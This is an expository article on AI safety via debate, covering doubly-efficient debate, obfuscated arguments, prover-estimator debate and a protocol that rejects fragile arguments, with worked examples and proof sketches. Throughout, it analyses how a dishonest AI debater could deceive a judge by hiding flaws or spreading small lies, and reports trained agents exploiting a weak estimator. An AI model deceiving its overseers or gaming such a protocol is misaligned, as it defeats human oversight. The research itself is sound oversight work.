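Adding the two numbers in step 2 lets each debater prevent the other from biasing the result. If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can see the other's number before choosing its own.

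Theorem 6.2 gives a dominant-strategy guarantee, assuming that M itself is right at least two times in three. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is no, an honest Bob keeps her chance of winning to at most 2/5. A single debate can therefore give the wrong verdict up to 2/5 of the time, but taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates reduces the error rate to about 1%.

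| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving game | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Fixed answers, full record | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random answers, full record | K²·T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The table leaves out constant factors. K measures how sensitive the program is to small errors.

### Small lies that add up

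The judge can only estimate what share of people would call a study flawed, so Alice can misstate that share slightly without being caught. If the plan has T judgements, errors as small as 1/T in each can together change the verdict completely. The theorem therefore covers only programs whose verdict such errors cannot easily change.

The condition compares O with another oracle O′, which stands for a population with slightly different opinions. A program M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every input x,

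|P[M says yes using O] − P[M says yes using O′]| < K × (the largest gap between O and O′ on any one question).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with two statistics about a yes-or-no question. One is the average answer. If everyone's probability of saying yes rises by 0.1 percentage points, the average also rises by 0.1 percentage points, so K is about 1. The other is the XOR of the answers, which is "yes" when an odd number of people say yes. If 1,000 people are all certain to say no, the XOR is certain to be "no". If each of them instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the XOR is "yes" 43% of the time, so K is at least 430.

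The proof treats a record with slightly wrong probabilities as a correct record for a slightly different population. If a probability is off by 1/d or more, Bob will almost certainly stop the debate and win. The precision d is 150K, so all the smaller lies together can change the probability of the verdict by at most K/d = 1/150.

Every program that runs for T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T. Because the number of human answers grows with K², debate saves human effort only when K is much smaller than √T.

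A majority vote shows how demanding this is. If n people are almost evenly split, K is about 0.8√n and K² is about 0.64n, which saves little over asking everyone. If they split 90 to 10, K stays below about 2.5 however many people vote. The method therefore saves substantial work only when the verdict is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a result is hardly worth computing if tiny errors can overturn it. That is convincing for the XOR, but courts and ethics committees have to decide close cases too.

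### Twenty million opinions

The number of human answers is constant in the sense that it does not depend on T. In the 2023 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = ⌈150K⌉ and have the judge collect 192·d²·log 100 answers about the disputed step. With K = 1, d is 150. The proof works only with natural logarithms, for which log 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs

192 × 150² × 4.6 ≈ 20 million answers.

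Alice wins the challenge if the share of these answers that agree with her is within 1/(4d), or 1/600, of the probability she stated. In the caffeine debate, between 74.83% and 75.17% of nearly 20 million people would have to call the study flawed.

The judge needs 20 million answers however many judgements the plan contains. If it contains only a thousand, the researcher would do much better to skip the debate and ask people about all of them. The debate saves human effort only when the plan has more than about 20 million judgements, or 80 million if K = 2 and 2 billion if K = 10.

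The version published at ICML 2024 has the same constants. They are choices that make the proof go through and not estimates of how many people a real debate would need. The 2/5 in the theorem, for example, is the sum

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50.

M may be wrong a third of the time, Alice can gain 1/150 by slightly misreporting her probabilities, and the rest covers sampling errors. But the definition of a debate protocol only requires the total error to be below one half. With K = 1, the same proof works if d is 20. An honest Alice then wins at least 59% of the time, a dishonest one at most 44%, and the judge needs about 350,000 answers. Replacing the paper's bound on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, cuts this by a factor of six, to about 59,000. That is more than 300 times fewer than 20 million, with the same theorem and almost the same proof, but still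 far too many people to ask about one caffeine study.

The debaters' computation also has large constant factors. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability from repeated samples of O, which takes about 80 million samples per step with K = 1 and a million steps. A real language model might output a probability directly instead of sampling, if its estimates were accurate enough.

Irving also checked Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean proof's constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or any other computing time. It also uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition,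 which makes the theorem slightly stronger. An outside source of randomness picks the answers in the Lean version, so the computer has not checked the step where Alice and Bob add their numbers.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". Irving formalized the proof mainly to learn Lean. Checking the proof by computer makes a mistake in the derivation very unlikely, but it cannot show that human judgement behaves like O.

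### Predicting what people would say

A real debater answers queries to O by predicting what people would say. For the theorem to apply with K = 1 and the paper's constants, an honest Alice must get each probability right to within 1/1,200. If 75% of people would call a study flawed and she says 76%, Bob stops the debate, the judge's sample reveals the gap, and Alice loses even if her final answer was right.

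Her predictions also have to be this accurate at every step, because a dishonest Bob will look for the worst one. The version with fixed answers has the same problem. If Alice predicts each judgement correctly 99.99% of the time and the record contains 10,000 of them, she has a 37% chance of getting them all right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may credit the debaters with too much power. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds when the debaters' or the judge's version of O is only approximately correct. Developers usually train a model to imitate human ratings from a limited sample, so in practice the judge's O would be wrong on some questions. A theorem could allow errors on a small set of questions chosen by an adversary, or on a random set, but the paper proves neither version.

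### Why debate survives a black box

A theorem about proofs *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved gains access to the same oracle. The 2018 debate theorem and the doubly-efficient debate theorems relativise, but IP = PSPACE does not.

The single-prover proof turns logic into arithmetic. It replaces "a and b" with a × b, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These match ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but the judge can also try other numbers, such as 7 and 12, for which "a and b" is 84. Testing such values can expose a false formula because two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the judge picks one of a million values at random, a false formula passes with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

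Human judgement has no values of this kind. People can say whether study 17 is flawed, but not what the answer would be if one of the bits in the question were a 7 instead of a 0 or 1. The judge in a debate only asks people ordinary questions, so it doesn't matter that nobody can inspect how they reach their answers.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can relativise for every computation. To see why, suppose the result is the XOR of a million fixed human answers, meaning it depends on whether an odd number of them are "yes". One wrong answer changes the result, so a judge facing a single prover would have to check them all. In a debate, Bob identifies the wrong answer and the judge checks only that one. The debate protocol fails on XOR only when the answers are random, because Alice can then divide her lie into small errors across all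 of them.

Chen and colleagues report that UK AISI's alignment team claims a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb when people set the standard of correctness. It doesn't apply when a computer can check correctness, as Lean does for formal proofs, because the judge's procedure can then be inspected and arithmetised.

Relativising doesn't make a theorem useful in practice, however. In the doubly-efficient model, the debaters and the judge all consult the same oracle, O, so the debaters have no intuitions that people lack. But much of the reason for wanting debate is that AI systems may develop such intuitions.

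### Arguments too long to write out

The doubly-efficient protocols apply only to problems for which a debater can write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving answer the objection that some computations have no such argument by citing the extended Church-Turing thesis, the widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so the version that people can check should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

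But a polynomial can be large. If putting a computation into steps that people could check squares its length, a million machine steps become a trillion. A debater writing a thousand steps a second would need about 32 years to write them all. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a model that has learned a fast rule of thumb from its training data. A full justification of the rule might be about as long as the whole data set.

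To describe such a system, they add a second oracle for the machine's own heuristics, which can answer yes, no or "don't know". It can answer everything that O can and more, and a longer computation that uses only O can reproduce each of its answers. This suggests a debate with two levels. Alice writes a short record that relies on the machine's heuristics, and Bob picks one entry to dispute. Alice expands only that entry into steps that people can check, and Bob picks one of those steps for the judge. If the short record has a million entries and each would expand into a million more, the debaters write two million entries instead of a trillion.

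The plan fails because of obfuscated arguments. Alice can write definite answers to questions on which the machine's oracle returns "don't know". If exactly one of these answers is wrong, Bob cannot tell which one to dispute. In the one-level protocol, by contrast, both debaters could find every answer in the record.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, he picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy wrongly says there is no factor, he shows the judge the prime and wins.

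This works only if Bob can make questions whose answers he knows and that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input irreversibly. Bob can easily set a puzzle that asks for an input with a particular kind of output, but making even one such puzzle together with its solution is hard. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. To count that answer against Alice, the judge would need assurance that Bob's question is no harder than the one she claims to have answered, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no general way to provide that assurance.

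## Prover-estimator debate

An honest critic loses to an obfuscated argument because the critic has to say where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic, Bob, is now called the estimator and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the paper in June 2025 with an error in a central definition, which they corrected in July 2026.

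### Betting against an estimate

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice says yes.

1. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small opening payoff if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims, with a rule for combining them. Here there are three, each of the form "this study is sound and shows a benefit", and the main claim is true if at least two of them are.
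4. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. These can depend on one another, so he may say that if the first study is flawed, the second probably is too.
5. Random draws settle the sub-claims according to Bob's probabilities, and the majority rule turns them into a yes or no for the main claim. If this result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
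6. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim in dispute, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
7. After d splits, a person judges the claim in dispute. Alice again gains or loses according to the gap between this verdict and Bob's estimate.

As in cross-examination, the evidence for the last step comes from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

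The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each step of the debate, reaching 1 at the final verdict. Here ρ measures how fragile Alice's argument is. For a majority of three true sub-claims, ρ is 1.5, so a debate with a single split has stakes of about 0.44 for the opening payoff, 0.67 for the consistency check and 1 for the verdict.

Suppose all three studies are sound, so Alice is right, and she plays honestly. Her average payoff depends on what Bob does:

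| Bob's estimates | Opening payoff | Consistency check | Human verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the main claim, 100% for each study | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the main claim, 60% for each study | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the main claim, 90% for each study | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob lies consistently. He says that each of the three pairs of studies has a 20% chance of failing together, which makes the main claim false 60% of the time. He is penalized when the person finds that a study he rated at 60% is sound. In the third row, his estimates for the studies are closer to the truth, and he gives each pair a 5% chance of failing. The draws then support the main claim 85% of the time, although he had put it at 40%, so his penalty is mainly for the inconsistency. He loses 0.58 in both rows, but would have lost 0.44 if he had told the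 truth.

### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

Suppose Alice is lying, and again defends the claim that a product of two large primes is prime by splitting the possible factors into ten intervals. When Bob had to pick the false sub-claim, he was right one time in ten. Now he can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim has a 1/10 chance of being false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

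She has to choose an interval and bet. Say she bets that Bob's 90% for "no factor in interval 7" is too low. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

(9/10) × 0.1 − (1/10) × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice bets the other way, the signs swap, and the sum is zero for any number of intervals q. If she splits interval 7 into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1/100 chance of containing the factor, and her next bet is also worth nothing. She gets no opening payoff because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero.

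In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that introduced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer who wrote it may not know either. The reviewer can still say that each block of code has a fair chance of containing a bug.

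Alice can profit only if she knows more about where the flaw is than Bob's estimates reflect. A commenter on the post asked what happens when she does. Irving answered that in the model, both debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one system would. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or context. If she is a different or stronger model, she may be able to steer through an argument in ways that Bob can't defend against.

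### Fragile arguments

Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose the number is prime and she defends that claim with the same ten intervals. One false sub-claim would be enough to make her argument fail, so Bob can again call the main claim false while giving each interval only a 1/10 chance of containing a factor. This turns his large error about the main claim into an error of 0.1 about each interval, so Alice gains 0.1 from the final verdict after one split, 0.01 after two and one millionth after six.

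The definition of ρ captures this. Take the correct answers to all the sub-claims, and consider any way of drawing answers at random in which each sub-claim comes out wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be independent or may occur together. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such way of drawing answers,

P[the main claim comes out wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

For three true sub-claims under majority vote, the main claim comes out wrong only if at least two sub-claims do. If each is wrong in 10 draws out of 100, there are 30 wrong answers to share out, enough to overturn at most 15 verdicts. So ρ is 15/10, or 1.5. The same counting gives other cases:

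| Rule for the main claim | Correct answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | All true | 1.5 |
| Majority of 9 | All true | 1.8 |
| Majority of 3 | Two true, one false | 2 |
| Both of 2 must be true | Both true | 2 |
| All of 100 must be true | All true | 100 |
| All of 100 must be true | One false | 1 |

The last two rows use the same rule. Alice needs every clause to be sound to show that a 100-clause contract contains no loophole, so ρ is 100. She needs only the clause with the loophole to show that the contract does contain one, so ρ is 1. Stability therefore favours a debater who can point to a known flaw over one who must rule out flaws everywhere. Li and colleagues showed that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to measure how many inputs a randomized checker has to read.

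The decomposition must also be *provable*, meaning that one of the strategies available to Alice answers the original question and every sub-question correctly and supplies the right evidence at the bottom. Stability isn't enough without this condition, as Irving explained in the comments. Rewriting a problem as polynomials, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, makes the argument stable by producing unlimited redundant evidence, but the debaters couldn't answer the resulting sub-claims.

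### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 concerns a pool of questions, each of length n, that have decompositions of width q and depth d.

- Completeness: if the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ of the pool, and provable on all but a fraction γ, Alice has an honest strategy that works on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions. On those it earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
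- Soundness: for each strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff over the pool to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a small margin. Bob's strategy is a circuit whose size is at most a constant times q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², and its gates may call on Alice's abilities.

With ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, ρ^11 is about 86, so an honest Alice earns at least 1/86, or about 0.0116. An Alice who is wrong on 30% of the questions can earn at most 0.0081 + η against a good Bob. If η is well below the difference of about 0.0035, Alice does better by being honest.

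Theorem 6.2 turns this into a statement about equilibrium. If the decomposition is stable and provable on nearly all of the pool, Alice answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly in any exact or approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with her as leader. In this theorem ε sets the accuracy, and η has to be about ε/ρ^(d+1). If Alice were wrong more often, Bob's best reply would push her payoff below what she could get by being honest, so she would not be in equilibrium.

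"Nearly all" is a strict condition, because losing one final verdict can take away as much reward as Alice gains from 86 honest debates. With ε = 0.05 and ten levels, the honest strategy must fail on well under one question in 1,700. So Alice must be *able* to answer the question and all its sub-questions more than 99.9% of the time, but the theorem guarantees only that she *will* answer more than 80% correctly. It shows that a capable debater has a reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't show that debate makes her more capable.

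### Why honesty pays

Completeness follows from a sum in which almost everything cancels. Let e_k be the error in Bob's estimate of the claim in dispute when there are k splits left. After the next split, let e_(k−1) be his largest error on any of the sub-claims. By stability, the draws give the wrong verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ·e_(k−1), so Bob's two sets of estimates are inconsistent by at least e_k − ρ·e_(k−1). The stake in this round is 1/ρ^k. On average Alice therefore gains at least

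(e_k − ρ·e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

Alice picks the sub-claim with the largest error, and the next round adds e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1), which cancels the last term from the current round. This continues until the human verdict adds e_0, which cancels the last term from the final round. Only e_d/ρ^d is left, where e_d is Bob's error on the original question.

The opening payoff adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1). Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and it equals that minimum when Bob tells the truth. This works because each split lets Bob shrink his error by a factor of up to ρ, and the stake grows by the same factor.

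The calculation assumes that the person who gives the final verdict is right. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, asked what happens if people tend to rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice words the sub-claims and chooses which one the person sees. If Bob predicts the biased verdict, his estimates may become inconsistent, and if he keeps them consistent, he loses at the end. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He thinks debate can at best speed up a much longer process in which people judge every branch of the argument, so if their bias makes that process unsafe, debate will be unsafe too.

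### Odds that Alice cannot beat

Soundness is harder to prove because Bob may be unable to work out whether any of the sub-claims is true. The proof constructs estimates for him that Alice cannot profitably bet against.

Suppose there are thousands of obfuscated arguments in which nine out of ten sub-claims are true. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability, which puts each sub-claim at 50%. Alice could profit by always betting that his estimates are too low, so Bob raises them. She might then profit by betting that his estimates are too high for wide intervals, which contain a factor more often than he allows for, so Bob lowers those estimates. He continues until no betting rule that Alice can compute earns her more than a small amount δ on average.

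Each correction is a step of online gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting numbers in response to losses that an adversary may choose. A theorem limits the average loss over a long series of steps. Every correction responds to a loss of at least δ, so the series must end within a number of steps proportional to 1/δ². A circuit can then apply the resulting list of corrections, running Alice's betting rules where it needs them.

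At that point Alice can't distinguish the true answers from random draws based on Bob's probabilities. If she could, she could bet profitably on the difference, and Bob would have corrected for it. She can therefore gain at most 2δ in each round. She also can't distinguish the opening draw from the truth, so it matches her answer about as often as the truth does. This gives the term P/ρ^(d+1), and the small gains from the opening and the rounds add up to η.

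Nobody can run this procedure, because it checks whether a betting rule beats Bob's estimates by comparing those estimates with the true answers, which might take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists but gives no usable way to find him, so a developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

The guarantee is average-case because the proof tests Bob's estimates over the whole pool. It is a Stackelberg guarantee because the proof fits those estimates to one strategy of Alice's. If she changes her strategy, she might profit until Bob adapts.

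### What stability saves

A decomposition that splits each claim three ways for ten levels has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 claims at the bottom, or leaves. If a lie affected just one leaf and Bob picked sub-claims at random, he would find it about once in 59,049 debates, too rarely to train on. With majority votes over true sub-claims, ρ^11 is only 86, so the honest payoff in prover-estimator debate is 1/86 of the final stake. Each debate needs a person to judge just one claim.

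Bob's computation is a different matter:

| Split (all sub-claims true) | Levels | Leaves | ρ^(d+1) | Bound on Bob's circuit, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 86 | 4.6 × 10¹¹·n |
| Majority of 9 | 5 | 59,049 | 34 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶·n |
| Both of 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷·n |

These figures omit the theorem's hidden constant. Even so, the bound for the majority of three is almost eight million times the computation needed to look at all 59,049 leaves, if one leaf takes about n steps. The bound grows more slowly than the tree, but it doesn't become the smaller of the two until the tree has 80 levels. By then the tree has about 10³⁸ leaves, and the honest payoff is less than one part in 10¹⁴. The proof has to work against every possible Alice, so a trained model might need far less computation than the bound. But the theorem alone gives no reason to expect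 a saving for an argument of realistic size.

Splitting each claim into more sub-claims doesn't solve the problem. A majority of nine instead of three reaches the same number of leaves in half as many levels and raises the honest payoff, but it makes the bound on Bob 30,000 times larger. Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and there are 512 combinations with nine sub-claims, compared with eight for three.

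Splitting a proof into two halves that must both be right saves nothing even in principle, although it is the most natural way to break up a computation and the halving game uses it. Here ρ is 2, so ρ^d equals the number of leaves, and the honest payoff is as small as the chance of finding a single wrong step by picking at random. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could decide any of these arguments with one human answer, but its debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

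### The error in the 2025 version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the 2025 preprint. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and fixed an error in its definition of stability, and became co-authors of the 2026 version.

The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are Bob's estimates for each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. It required small errors in these estimates to have an even smaller effect on the main claim. But it considered only cases where every estimate was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were.

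This leaves out the Bob who gives each sound study a 90% chance of being sound and says that the studies fail in pairs. If the first study turns out to be flawed, he gives the second a 50% chance of being flawed too. That conditional estimate is wrong by 50 points, so the old definition with ε near 10% doesn't apply to him, even though his overall estimate for each study is wrong by only 10 points.

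| Bob's errors on three sound studies | Each study comes out flawed | Main claim comes out false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% |
| In pairs | 10% | 15% |

The 2026 definition limits only the overall probability of error for each sub-claim and allows the errors to occur together in any way, so it covers both rows.

This changes what stability means. In the preprint, ρ was below 1, and the main theorem used 1/2, so errors at least halved with each level up. Brown-Cohen and Irving described this version in their post, where they said that if Bob believes each sub-claim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with about 95%. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1, because Bob can always put all his allowed error on one combination of answers that overturns the verdict. Errors may now grow with each level up, and the protocol works as long as they grow slowly.

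The corrected theorem is also easier to use. For ε = 0.05, the preprint's version required splits of at least 160 sub-claims, up to a constant factor. Its bound on Bob grew like 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims, and 2^(2q) is about 10⁹⁶ when q = 160.

### Does this solve obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into sub-claims. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it, but the 2026 version has the same title.

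Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, questioned this. He wrote that if obfuscation now threatens only completeness, most people who know about the problem should see the result as a significant advance. He asked whether Barnes was instead concerned that Bob's circuits might be too large to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

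She is right about those examples. One was an honest proof that a primality test works, which depends on every lemma being true. If a proof like that has 1,000 steps, Bob can spread his doubt over all of them, and Alice's honest payoff falls to about a thousandth of the final stake. The protocol provides soundness without asking the judge to decide which arguments look suspicious, but it treats a long honest proof much like an obfuscated one.

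Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since the limit on a liar's payoff holds with or without it. They leave open whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment in a reply to it. The distinction between usefulness and safety is correct, but without a stable argument an honest Alice may get no higher payoff than a liar, and training would then give her no incentive to be honest.

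The 2025 preprint proposes one source of stable arguments. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement in an argument, Alice can replace the judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. Von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when all three use the same data and are wrong whenever it is faulty.

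More queries to the oracle cannot establish that pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that the construction can fail unnoticed if the evidence is correlated, though its author says no specialist has checked the argument.

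One reason Barnes saw for hope is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She suspected that the honest side in her own experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model might translate well from a language for which nobody has parallel texts, yet be unable to give a person compact evidence for its translations.

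She also hopes for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters *would* know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma is plausible, but nobody can do that for a claim that an interval contains a factor of a large number. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments like those mathematicians make. It still wouldn't work for knowledge that a model can't support with an argument people could understand.

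### Advice to experimenters

Brown-Cohen and Irving think that the protocol may be too restrictive to train on exactly as written. They recommend that experiments keep four of its features:

- Alice both splits the claims and chooses which sub-claim to pursue, while Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty.
- Alice earns a reward in each round only by predicting the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent.
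- A person judges Bob's estimate directly in the last round.
- Training aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads.

Irving wrote in the comments that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He wanted new data sets that probe for them, and more trials with human participants. Barnes recommended informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would test whether these judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a small margin takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument.

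Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide whether the proof uses some other named theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the dispute by checking the mathematics. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

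Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on prover-estimator games and found that the agents did not reliably learn the equilibrium behaviour. Some settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others on equilibria in which their moves carried no information. These results are consistent with Theorem 6.2, which applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium between a capable prover and an estimator that replies almost as well as possible. The theorem does not cover a prover that exploits a weak estimator, and it gives no method for training a better estimator.

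## Debate that rejects fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to find probabilities that Alice can't profitably bet against, and nobody knows a practical way to do this. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that doesn't require him to. Alice instead has to say whether each of her sub-claims is true. If Bob shows that her verdict depends too much on single sub-claims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random to debate next.

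### Ninety-nine papers

In the paper's example, Alice is an AI agent that has finished a research project in quantitative social science. One claim in her write-up is that a certain statistical modelling assumption is sound. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose the area has 99 published papers. Each sub-claim then has the form "this paper is correct and supports the assumption".

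1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into q sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Under the agreed rule, here a majority vote, her answers must lead to her verdict, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile the verdict is, given her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the claim in dispute, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
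5. After d splits, a person judges the claim in dispute. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

Say Alice reports that 66 papers support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if the main claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption and she must have misreported at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of choosing a misreported one, without having to read any of the papers.

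If Alice reports only 50 supporting papers, one false report could have decided the vote, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1/50. Step 3 is meant to prevent this. Fragility is 1 divided by Bob's worst-case chance, so it is 66/17, or about 3.9, for the first argument and 50 for the second. With a limit of 4, the first argument passes and the second loses immediately, even if all of Alice's answers are correct.

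Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They say one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step but would collapse if a single step were wrong. That is reasonable for a survey of published papers but harder to accept for a mathematical proof, where every lemma has to hold.

### Counting the ways to overturn a verdict

Other rules need a general definition. Let f be the rule that turns q answers into a verdict, and let z be the answers Alice gave. A set B of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing every answer in B changes the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the solution of a linear program, which here means finding the largest total weight that the sensitive blocks can carry:

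fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B

with w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

The second condition limits the total weight of the blocks containing any one sub-claim to 1. If no two blocks overlap, each can have weight 1, and the program counts the separate ways to overturn the verdict. In the 50-to-49 vote, each of the 50 supporting papers is its own block, so the answer is 50. With 66 supporting papers, the blocks overlap. The papers can carry a total weight of at most 66. Each block contains at least 17 papers, so its weight counts at least 17 times toward that limit, and the blocks' total weight can't exceed 66/17.

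The definition shows why this quantity equals ρ in prover-estimator debate. If we pick a block with probability proportional to its weight and reverse the answers in it, the verdict always changes, although no single answer changes with probability above 1/ρ. A dishonest Bob could use this method to spread his doubts thinly over an honest argument, and here it is the best way for a dishonest Alice to spread her lies.

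Each linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights t_i on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i

with t_i ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The weights give Bob his sampling probabilities. He picks sub-claim i with probability

p_i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_q).

For the 99 papers, the weight t_i is 1/17 for each paper that Alice counts in favour and zero for the rest. Any block that overturns the verdict contains at least 17 of the papers in favour, so its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all 66 papers in favour add up to 66/17, and Bob picks each of these papers with probability 1/66.

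Bob checks some sub-claims more often than others when they matter more to the verdict. Suppose the assumption is sound only if the data set is reliable and at least two of three papers support it, and Alice answers "true" to all four sub-claims. She could overturn the verdict with one lie about the data set, but she would need to lie about two of the papers to do the same. The optimal weights are 1 for the data set and 1/2 for each paper, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore checks the data set 40% of the time and each paper 20% of the time. Whether Alice lied about the data set or about two papers, he has a 40% chance of picking a false answer. If he picked all four equally often, Alice would lie about the data set and he would catch her only 25% of the time.

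Solving the dual is easy for a majority vote because the papers are interchangeable. Writing out the full program would be impractical even in this case, since there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 17 papers from 66. The protocol therefore needs a rule simple enough for Bob to find the weights without writing out the program. Li and colleagues assume that the debaters and the judge agree on a simple rule before the debate starts.

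### Catching a lie

By Theorem 4.2, if Alice's answer to the original question is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy she uses.

To prove it, suppose that Alice's answer to the disputed claim is false and that she passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly.

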